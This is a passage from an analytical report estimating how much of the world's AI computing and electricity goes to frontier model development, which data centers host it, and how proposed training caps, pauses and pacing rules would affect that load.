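| Development's share of developers' computing | 50–70% | 19–27% | 25–34 | 2.5–3.4 |
| Average draw as a share of maximum | 50–80% | 23% | 21–34 | 2.1–3.4 |
| Facility overhead | 1.1–1.4 | 23% | 27–34 | 2.7–3.4 |
| Final runs' share of development | 5–25% | 23% | 29 | 1.5–7.4 |

The share of development computing that goes to final runs can change the estimate for those runs fivefold, while every other input changes it by a factor of 1.6 or less. A record of how even one frontier developer divided its development computing would therefore improve the estimate far more than better chip counts would.

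No single input dominates the estimate for all development. Average power draw has the largest effect on terawatt-hours but doesn't affect the share of computing, and it cancels out of the share of electricity if everyone's chips are about equally busy. A longer installation delay reduces the number of chips operating worldwide, which raises the five developers' share. It also lowers their electricity use, because fewer of Google's and Meta's chips are running.

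If the errors are independent, frontier development takes roughly 17% to 31% of the world's AI computing and uses 20 to 40 terawatt-hours a year. Final runs take 1% to 6% of the world's AI computing and use about 1 to 8 terawatt-hours a year.

The calculation assumes that all five companies devote the same fraction of their computing to development, although the evidence for that fraction comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and SpaceXAI have fewer paying users for their models and probably devote a larger fraction to development. If those two companies devoted 80%, frontier development would take 25% of the world's AI computing.

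### The five developers' share in 2026

The five developers' share rose from 29% at the end of 2024, when they used 1.46 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents in operation, to 38% a year later. The 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, and Epoch AI describes its allocation for DeepMind as "a fairly unprincipled guess". But the combined share of the other three companies also rose, from 16% to 22%. Estimating OpenAI's use from its spending instead of its power disclosure still gives a rise for those three, from 18% to about 22%.

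OpenAI and Anthropic are still growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, while the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI. Chip rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026, roughly canceling the usual yearly gain in computing per dollar, so each company's computing should grow about as fast as its spending this year. These growth rates imply about 5.2 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 4.8 million for Anthropic by the end of 2026.

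Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by then, which would give them nearly 12 million H100-equivalents together. That looks high for Anthropic. At $1.75 an hour, its third-quarter bill of nearly $10 billion would cover the rental of about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. If that number grew fourfold a year from the middle of the quarter, it would reach 4.4 million by the end of the year.

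SpaceXAI's share of the world's AI computing is probably falling, because SpaceX now rents much of its capacity to competitors. Anthropic took over all of SpaceX's older Memphis site, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Google agreed to rent about as much computing starting in October. SpaceXAI may have around 1.4 million H100-equivalents left at the end of 2026, slightly more than twice its total a year earlier. These deals move computing from one frontier developer to another, so adding SpaceX's sites to Anthropic's contracts would count the same chips twice.

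Epoch AI has not published 2026 estimates for DeepMind and Meta. If their computing power grows as fast as the world's stock, DeepMind will use about 4.1 million H100-equivalents and Meta about 2.6 million. The five developers would then use 18 to 20 million of the 42 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of the year, or 43% to 48%.

If the added chips deliver 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, as Nvidia's Blackwell generation does, the five developers' sites will be able to draw 20 to 22 gigawatts by then. If development's share is still 60% and average draw is still 70% of capacity, frontier development will use electricity at a rate of 75 to 80 terawatt-hours a year, more than two and a half times the rate in late 2025. If development's share falls to 50%, the rate will be 61 to 67 terawatt-hours a year.

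The developers' share cannot rise at this pace for long. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the total each year, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. As less capacity remains for them to take over from other users, their growth will depend on how many new chips the industry can make and power. A projection to 2030 should cap the frontier share or slow its growth, because extending the recent trend would eventually give five companies more chips than exist.

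## Finding where frontier training happens

The five frontier developers spread their computing over dozens of data centers. But a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips that can exchange results almost instantly, and few sites have them. Analysts can find those sites and estimate their power fairly well, but they have much more trouble finding out what the chips there are doing.

### Why large runs need chips close together

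During pretraining, chips that share the work on one part of the model exchange results many times within each step. The links between them get slower with distance. In Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, up to 72 chips in one rack exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta*. Links between racks run at 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) a second, so the connection inside a rack is 18 times as fast.

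Distance also adds delay. A signal in an optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so crossing a 200-meter building and returning takes 2 microseconds. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are roughly 700 miles apart, so a round trip between them takes at least 11 milliseconds. According to Converge Digest, Microsoft packed the Atlanta chips so densely to reduce the delay between chips.

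How much the delay matters depends on how often the chips exchange results. If a training step takes ten seconds and distant chips exchange results a thousand times during it, the delay adds 11 seconds and more than doubles the time. If each site instead works through its own batch of text, and the sites combine their corrections once at the end of the step, the delay lengthens the step by only about 0.1%. The volume of data is then the bigger problem. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 2 terabytes, which would take 20 seconds to send over a single 800-gigabit-per-second link. A company that trains over several sites therefore needs many fibers between them.

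Microsoft has built such a network. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes separate layers for traffic within a rack, within a site and between sites. Each phase of a job runs where the links suit it. Microsoft spread the network across several regions largely because of electricity. SiliconANGLE reports that this lets the company draw on different power sources without exhausting any one of them.

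Amazon's Project Rainier, built for Anthropic, also spans more than one site. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Rainier extended over three states and that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS's Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* adds that Anthropic had begun training on nearly half a million of those chips "across multiple data centres". But the head of Amazon's cloud business said that same month that about 500,000 were running in Indiana alone, so the training cluster may have been seven neighboring buildings on one campus. A description of a training run that used distant sites would be stronger evidence of multi-site training than the existence of a network that could join them.

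### How analysts find and measure a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group builds its public database of AI data centers. The group starts from news reports, permits, company announcements and satellite images. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Images of Madison County showed a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Large cooling units, rows of diesel generators and a substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

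Analysts can also make a first estimate of power use from the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. They count and measure the fans, then calculate how much heat equipment of that size can remove. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, for which Epoch AI's formula gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to 212 megawatts. The two figures agree closely, but this checks only the cooling estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computers in each building at just 79 megawatts, so cooling capacity can far exceed the load it serves.

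A chip count is better evidence when a company discloses one. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, the first group of chips at Colossus 2, its newer site in Memphis, has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s drawing 210 megawatts. The next two groups added 220 megawatts and at least 400, for a total of at least 830. Epoch AI multiplies the servers' power by 1.14 to include network and other equipment, which gives the 946 megawatts listed for mid-2026 in its *Colossus 2*.

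Permits and power filings show what a company plans to build. Air-quality permits list the generators or gas turbines and often include blueprints, but at the largest sites the backup generators increasingly cover only part of the load. Plans submitted to grid operators can be far ahead of construction. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists 369 megawatts of computers in the one building operating there and expects the second to begin operating in 2027.

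Utility records can also omit a site. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, Colossus 2 runs on its own gas turbines and batteries, and only the older site, Colossus 1, has grid power. Utility sales in Memphis would therefore leave out most of the electricity the two sites use.

About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At the campus Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, estimates of each building's total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify equipment. At Mount Pleasant, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Many Amazon buildings have no visible cooling units.

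Analysts can also mistake a finished building for a working one. A mid-2026 Epoch AI ranking listed Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, as the world's largest AI data center, with 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, lowers the May figure to 419,000 because some of the weatherproof tents that house the chips looked complete but were not yet running. Infrared drone video from August showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents in one group (67%), which closely matches the share of the adjacent gas plant's turbine capacity that was running, 138.8 of 200 megawatts (69%).

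The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one way to verify future AI agreements. Imagery works well for confirming that a site exists and estimating its rough size, but an agreement that limited training would also need evidence from inside the building.

### The largest sites in 2026

The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracked on November 30, 2026 had 15.7 gigawatts of power for computers, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. The table lists the five largest and other leading campuses of SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google. The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025 and that the number grew 2.6-fold a year, reaching 38 million in November 2026.

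| Site | Computer power (MW) | Thousand H100-equivalents | World share, November 2026 | World share, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475 | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Project Rainier, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Meta Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 676 | 770 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
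| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 446 | 1.2% | – |
| Google Pryor, Oklahoma | 368 | 637 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 340 | 276 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Google New Albany, Ohio | 333 | 324 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 | 199 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

At the end of 2025, the Rainier campus in Indiana held about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the two Colossus sites combined held about the same. Rainier has since grown by three quarters, but its share has fallen because capacity elsewhere grew faster.

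Some of the newest additions are estimates. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* includes two buildings that it expected to open around November 1, while Oracle had confirmed delivery of six of the eight in September. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses a rule of thumb for how long a building takes to open after its roof is complete to estimate the site's last 127 megawatts. The figure for Prometheus assumes that two gas plants reached full operation on schedule.

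| Site | User | Electricity supply | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | On-site gas and batteries | Several tenants, split unknown |
| Project Rainier, New Carlisle | Anthropic | PJM grid | Trains and runs Claude |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | ERCOT grid and on-site gas | Split unknown |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | PJM grid and on-site gas | Split unknown |
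| Fairwater Atlanta | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Georgia Power | Probably training for OpenAI |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | MISO grid | Probably training for OpenAI |
| Google Pryor | Google, possibly DeepMind | SPP grid | Unknown |
| Colossus 1 | Anthropic | TVA grid and on-site gas | Built for training, current use unknown |
| Google New Albany | Google, possibly DeepMind | PJM grid | Unknown |
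| Google Omaha | Google, possibly DeepMind | SPP grid | Unknown |

Cursor is a coding-tool company owned by SpaceX. PJM runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and SPP covers much of the Great Plains. TVA is a federally owned utility in and around Tennessee.

The evidence about use gets weaker toward the bottom of the table. Epoch AI marks DeepMind's use of the three Google campuses as speculative, including in its *Google Pryor (North)* and *Google New Albany*. It says only that Fairwater "likely" provides training compute for OpenAI. Ownership can also be unclear. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* listed Meta as the speculative owner and user of the chips at a large Iowa site, and cut the site's projected computing by more than a third on the same day.

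### How concentrated the capacity is

The five largest sites hold 4.85 million H100-equivalents, or 13% of the world's AI computing. As a check, the same sites have 28% of the computer power in Epoch AI's database, which Epoch estimates covers 46% of the world's AI computing. Multiplying the two percentages also gives 13%. But the coverage could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, so the five sites could hold between 8% and 22%.

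The published figures allow only a range for the ten largest sites. Adding Pryor, Fairwater Wisconsin, Google New Albany, Lake Mariner in New York and Colossus 1 to the five largest brings the total to 6.8 million, or 18%. Some other site may be larger than the smallest of these, but no site that Epoch AI tracks outside the top five is larger than Fairwater Atlanta, which is fifth. The total for ten sites therefore cannot exceed 8.7 million, or 23%, unless the database has missed a very large site. In *Largest AI Data Center*, the notes to its ranking, Epoch AI considers it unlikely that many sites are larger than those it has identified.

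These shares are modest for an industry in which five companies owned 71% of the computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Each of those companies owns many sites. The largest single site's share has also changed little, from about 3.3% at the end of 2024 (Colossus 1) to 2.9% a year later (Rainier) and 3.9% in November 2026 (Colossus 2). The computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, only a little faster than the world total, which doubles in just under nine.

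The planned sites would do little to change this. Fairwater Wisconsin is due to reach 4.5 million H100-equivalents in May 2028. That will be 3% of the world's capacity if the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, or a little over 4% if growth slows to a doubling each year.

An individual developer's computing can be far more concentrated than the industry's. At the end of 2025, the two Colossus sites held nearly 90% of SpaceXAI's computing, and New Carlisle held about 40% of Anthropic's. Abilene held 15% of OpenAI's, or 37% if all of Fairwater Atlanta is included. Prometheus had less than 10% of the capacity of Meta's frontier laboratory. A fault or a new local rule at a single site would have affected SpaceXAI much more than OpenAI.

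### Why a site's size reveals little about its use

Colossus 1 opened in 2024 in a former appliance factory, and xAI and Nvidia described it as the largest single training cluster in the world, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. In May 2026, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, rented the whole site to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* says the deal covered more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips, and assumes that Anthropic was using them by June 1. A different company now decided what to run on the site, but the building, chips and power supply were the same, and the only visible change in a satellite image from June 15 was a set of solar panels.

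Anthropic's payment of $1.25 billion a month also covers part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. At Google's price, Anthropic's payment would cover about 380,000 H100-equivalents, which suggests that it rents roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2 on top of all of Colossus 1. Anthropic may be paying a different rate, so this is only a rough guide to how the tenants divide Colossus 2.

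Because of the rental, Epoch AI's data can also be misleading. Its ranking of record sites lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, almost two years before the deal, because it shows the current user for every earlier date. An analyst who used that table to add up Anthropic's computing for 2024 would include a competitor's main training cluster.

Even a site with one user can do several kinds of work. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) describes the Indiana chips as "dedicated to training and running" Claude. The Fairwater network handles pretraining, synthetic data and later tuning. A company may also use only part of a cluster for a training run. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models but used 32,000 GPUs to train Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025.

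GPT-6 probably trained on a little over 100,000 chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. This is a quarter of the capacity at Abilene and a sixth of the capacity at Colossus 2, which leaves room for experiments, other runs and serving. At least ten sites now have 250,000 H100-equivalents or more, so any of them could host a run of this size.

### How much training the largest sites could hold

No one has published the share of frontier training done at the five or ten largest sites, but the capacity figures limit what it could be. By November 2026, the five developers were probably using about 17 million H100-equivalents, including about 10 million for development and 1 million for final training runs. The table assumes that these developers use all the capacity at the largest sites, which is doubtful for some of the Google campuses.

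| | Five largest sites | Ten largest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing | 13% | 18–23% |
| Share of frontier development if 60% of each site's computing goes to it | 28% | 40–51% |
| Share of frontier development if the sites do nothing else | 47% | 66–84% |
| Share of final training runs | 0–100% | 0–100% |

More than half of frontier development must therefore take place outside the five largest sites. This follows from the sites' size, however their chips are used, though a large error in the estimate of the developers' total would weaken it. The middle row is a better guess than the maximum because companies also serve users from these sites. If the largest sites devoted 80% of their computing to development, the top five would account for 37% of frontier development.

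Colossus 2 alone could hold all the final runs at once, but so could the developers' other sites. A high share is likely to be at the big campuses because the runs need fast links, but I would not put a percentage on it. It is reasonable to call the final run of a single model concentrated, since it usually needs one very large cluster or a few. Frontier development as a whole is less concentrated, and the evidence suggests that it is spread across a few dozen sites, with perhaps half of the work at the ten largest.

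### What a grid operator sees

Epoch AI estimates that the data centers it tracks use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest. The eight buildings at Abilene could draw 147 megawatts each, or 1,176 in total, so their average load should be roughly 700 to 940 megawatts. Epoch's range covers all kinds of work. Training runs around the clock, so it is probably near the top of the range, and serving is lower unless the company fills the quiet hours with experiments or data generation.

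From second to second, training is the harder load to manage because all the chips in a run calculate and wait in step. If one job filled all of Abilene and its power changed by half, which is within the range the IEA describes, demand would rise or fall by almost 600 megawatts, comparable to a sizable power station stopping or starting without warning. The same proportional change in a run with a peak of 250 megawatts would be about 125 megawatts.

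Other jobs at a site dampen these swings if the jobs are independent. When ten equal jobs rise and fall at random, their combined power typically swings about a third as much, in percentage terms, as the power of any one job. The effect is strongest for serving, because a large site handles many thousands of requests that start and finish at different times. A site that trains one large model is therefore harder for the grid to handle than a site of the same size with many users, even if both use the same energy over a month.

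Companies can smooth the load before it reaches the grid. At Fairwater, according to Windows Report, Microsoft combines power controls on the chips, on-site energy storage and "supplementary workloads" that fill the gaps. These workloads use extra electricity, which is wasted unless their results are useful, although the article says the approach stabilizes power without waste. If chips would otherwise drop to half power for a fifth of the time, filling every gap raises their consumption by 11%. Batteries avoid most of that increase. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI has to manage the swings with its own batteries and turbines.

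Training and much serving can take place far from users, which lets companies build where they can get power soonest. A signal can cross the United States and return in about 40 milliseconds, a delay few people would notice in an answer that takes several seconds. This helps explain why companies train and serve at the same remote campuses. Epoch AI's database has 15 sites in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. According to Epoch AI, many new sites are close to major power infrastructure and fiber networks.

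A training run is also easier to pause. The software regularly saves the model's state, so operators can stop the chips and later resume from the last save without users noticing. A company serving users can't make them wait for hours, though it can send their requests to another region with spare chips. Experiments and data generation are even easier to postpone because they consist of many separate jobs.

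The main obstacle to pausing is the cost of idle chips. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour and uses 1.28 kilowatt-hours in that time, so pausing it gives up about $1,560 of computing for every megawatt-hour saved, while the electricity costs about $70. Stopping a 250-megawatt run for four hours would save $70,000 of electricity but lose $1.56 million of chip time. Ordinary changes in the price of power are therefore unlikely to persuade a developer to pause.

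An earlier grid connection could make it worthwhile for a company to switch off its chips when electricity demand is highest. Suppose a utility offers to connect a new site sooner if the company agrees to switch off for up to 100 hours a year. The company would lose about four days of computing a year, or 42 days over ten years, which is much less than it would lose by waiting six months for a connection. The utility would gain a large customer without having to build for the few hours of highest demand, provided the company can stop when asked. A company can promise that more easily for chips that train models than for chips that serve customers.

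## Working out which computing a training cap would cover

A cap on frontier training could limit the size of each run, the share of its chips that a company uses for research, or the chips themselves. Depending on the choice, anywhere from none to about a third of the world's AI computing would have to stop on the first day, or more if the cap also covered serving. The newer word "pacing" doesn't narrow this down. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what it means, so opponents attack measures that its supporters never wanted.

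How much electricity a training cap could affect depends on which activities it covers and how much of that computing is above the limit when the cap takes effect. A cap with a high limit can cover a lot of computing but restrict very little of it. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers used about 2% to 6% of the world's AI computing for final training runs and 19% to 26% for all development. The percentages below are also shares of the world's AI computing at that time.

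### A ceiling on the size of each run

A treaty could prohibit any training run that uses more than a certain number of FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. This draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The table shows what a run at each of four ceilings would take, assuming H100 chips, 16-bit format and 40% utilization, as for Grok 4, and a rental price of $2 an hour.

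| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Electricity | Examples of models above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 700 million | $1.4 billion | 900 GWh | None known |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | 90 GWh | Grok 4, probably GPT-6 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | 9 GWh | Also GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $1.4 million | 0.9 GWh | Also DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B |

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not stop any training run today. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would stop the largest runs, but companies could still train models up to that limit, so it would save only the computing above it. For a run the size of Grok 4's, that is 80% of the computing. If such runs take 80% of the computing in final training runs, as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI, the ceiling would remove 64% of the computing in final runs, or between 1% and 4% of the world's AI computing.

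At 10^24 FLOP, nearly all the computing in frontier final runs is above the ceiling, and the rule would cover many companies outside the top five. A company with 1,000 H100s could do that much training in a month. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues report, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24. MiniMax and Z.ai have probably exceeded the ceiling too. MiniMax spent $32 million on final runs and Z.ai spent $27 million, enough for about 23 and 19 runs at the ceiling at $1.4 million each, or half as many if utilization was 20%. Unless each company spread its money evenly over that many models, at least one of its runs exceeded the ceiling.

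These additional developers use little electricity. About 125 training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's would use as much as Grok 4's. Lowering the ceiling therefore gives inspectors many more companies to watch but covers little more electricity use.

A ceiling on each run also wouldn't limit the number of runs. At the end of 2025, the five developers had about 3.7 million H100-equivalents doing development work, enough for roughly 46,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. Most experiments are probably smaller than that and could continue. Companies could also keep producing synthetic data, because that is inference with an existing model.

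Reinforcement learning counts toward the ceiling if the treaty includes every operation in the final run, but counting operations understates its electricity use. At the low utilization assumed for Grok 4, a developer at the ceiling that moved a fifth of its operations to reinforcement learning would use 60% more electricity for the same number of operations. If the treaty counted only the operations that adjust the model's parameters, it would exclude much of reinforcement learning.

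### What else the draft treaty restricts

Besides a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the draft by Scher and colleagues would have a coalition led by the United States and China approve and monitor every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need no approval. The coalition would also ban research into better algorithms for general AI, because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold a year. At that rate, the coalition would have to lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years to hold capability steady with a ceiling alone.

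The research ban would cover most of frontier developers' experiments, whatever their size. Whether it would cover generating synthetic data is less clear, because chips doing that look to an inspector much like chips serving customers, which the draft permits. But a company has little reason to prepare data for a model it is not allowed to train, so most of that computing would probably stop too. Serving falls outside the restrictions, since companies could keep running today's models on existing chips. The draft also makes exceptions for application-specific AI such as self-driving cars.

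The draft therefore covers more than the 23% of AI computing that the five developers use for development. Including Chinese frontier developers brings the figure to about 26%. All training takes 40% to 53% of AI computing, so other companies' training accounts for 14 to 27 percentage points. Much of that goes to advertising models, speech recognizers and other narrow systems. If a third (a guess) of other companies' training is large or general enough for the draft to prohibit, the total reaches 31% to 35%. A fair range is 26% to 35%, or about 34 to 49 terawatt-hours a year at the pace of late 2025.

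No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. An energy analyst can treat its coverage as a rough upper limit, because a training cap could hardly cover much more without also restricting the use of existing models.

### A freeze at today's largest run

A freeze would let companies repeat their largest training runs to date but not exceed them, so it would prevent no computing until a company would otherwise have started a larger run. If GPT-6's successor would have used 400,000 chips, as Nvidia's chief executive has suggested, instead of about 100,000, a freeze would prevent roughly three quarters of that run's computing, assuming the same type of chip and the same number of days.

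In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt similar shared limits, based instead on pretraining loss (how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text) and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

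A limit on loss would affect electricity differently from a limit on FLOP. Suppose that each year better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given loss by a factor of three, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for capability, and chips become 1.4 times as efficient. A pretraining run held at the same loss would then use about a quarter as much electricity a year later. The developer could use the freed chips for reinforcement learning without breaking the rule, so the site's total electricity use might not fall.

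*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) uses "freeze" in a second sense, to mean a rule against doing AI research with models above a chosen level of capability. That kind of freeze does not limit computing.

### A timed pause

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the parameters that a thief could copy). Amodei would postpone the run further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

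EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay applies to pretraining but not to the rest of Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic can still run experiments, generate data, serve models, and do reinforcement learning on models it has already pretrained.

Anthropic hasn't published the size of the planned run. If the run resembles GPT-6's, it needs about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the world's AI computing in late 2026, and draws 150 to 225 megawatts on average. Over six weeks, that comes to 0.15 to 0.23 terawatt-hours, about as much as the world's AI-focused data centers used in 9 to 13 hours of 2025. The delay could save at most this much before January, and only if the chips stood idle. The run would use the same electricity later.

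Even that may overstate the change. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Amodei calls the delay substantial, and other readers point to the researchers Anthropic has moved into safety work, but an outsider can't tell from either what the chips would otherwise have been doing. To detect an effect on electricity, an outsider would need the site's load before and during the delay and a record of the jobs run there.

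If all five frontier developers paused their final runs at the same time, including post-training, the pause would cover 2% to 6% of AI computing while it lasted. A pause on all development would cover about ten times as much as the central estimate for final runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, includes an option to require companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers and leave idle any chips they couldn't use that way. This would stop experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and would cover 19% to 26% of AI computing.

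That proposal is for a US law, but all five developers belong to American companies, so an international version would add only about three percentage points, by covering Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies could generate training data in advance for use once the pause ends. Electricity use could therefore rise in the months before an expected pause, and a utility that used those months as its baseline would overestimate the saving.

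### Pacing rules that set no limit on computing

Most of Amodei's proposals would not change the computing load. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recommends placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. He says that pacing does not mean halting model training. The coordination and the agreements could eventually produce a limit on computing, but the essay doesn't set one.

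*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with risk assessments, testing and a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he would let the government block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Until officials used that power, no computing would be above a limit. If they blocked one run the size of GPT-6's, about 0.6% of computing would be above it.

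The speed limit is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers keep using the best model already in use during the wait, so their chips can keep running.

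A rule's effect on electricity use is a poor guide to its effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. In the same forecasting model, a 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI takes over more of the research, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The waiting period would slow progress more, even though it could leave every chip in use. Both estimates come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty.

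Britain has announced no limit on computing as part of its proposed Manchester Compact, so an energy forecast should assume the compact has no effect unless negotiators add one. The government plans to promote the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes the compact's central principle as lasting human control over AI systems. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

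### A limit on each company's development computing

Regulators could limit the share of a company's computing that goes to development, instead of restricting individual runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping "capabilities R&D" at 15%. The cap covers experiments, data generation and filtering, training, and any inference inside the company that supports them, such as the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. It excludes safety research that does little to improve capabilities, as well as serving customers, except for any output that the company later trains on.

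This definition classifies computing by its purpose, so it doesn't miscount inference that is really part of development. In the accompanying example, a made-up company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities R&D and 19% for customers. The 64% is close to the 60% development share that real accounts support.

A company at 60% would have to move 45% of its computing to something else. Since the five developers use 38% of the world's AI computing, the excess is about 17% of the world total, or 22 terawatt-hours a year at the pace of late 2025. If the starting share is 50% to 67% instead, the excess is 13% to 20% of the world total. These figures would be slightly lower if some of the starting share is safety research that the cap exempts.

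A cap on the share of computing used for development would still let the amount grow. OpenAI's computing has been tripling each year. At that rate, 15% of its fleet would equal 60% of today's fleet after about 15 months, and its development computing could then pass its present level without breaking the rule. Larsen and Dean want the cap to give governments about a year to agree on something more durable, such as the Institute's treaty. For a forecast to 2030, whether the cap limits the share or the amount matters more than whether the share is 10% or 20%.

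Enforcing the cap requires records of what every chip is doing. In the version on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies log each job and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They think additional safeguards could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, the error would be as large as the central estimate for all of the company's final training runs. Such audits would be accurate enough to enforce a 15% cap but could miss a prohibited run.

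The AI Futures Project notes that a company could also pay another firm to generate synthetic data or reinforcement learning attempts. The seller's chips would appear to be serving a customer, so the developer's reported share would fall while electricity use stayed the same. The group suggests banning developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It also offers a stricter division of computing, with at least 70% for outside customers, 25% for safety research that companies must publish, and only 5% for capabilities work. About 21% of the world's AI computing would then be above the limit, but nearly half of that could still be used for safety research.

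### A limit on the chips themselves

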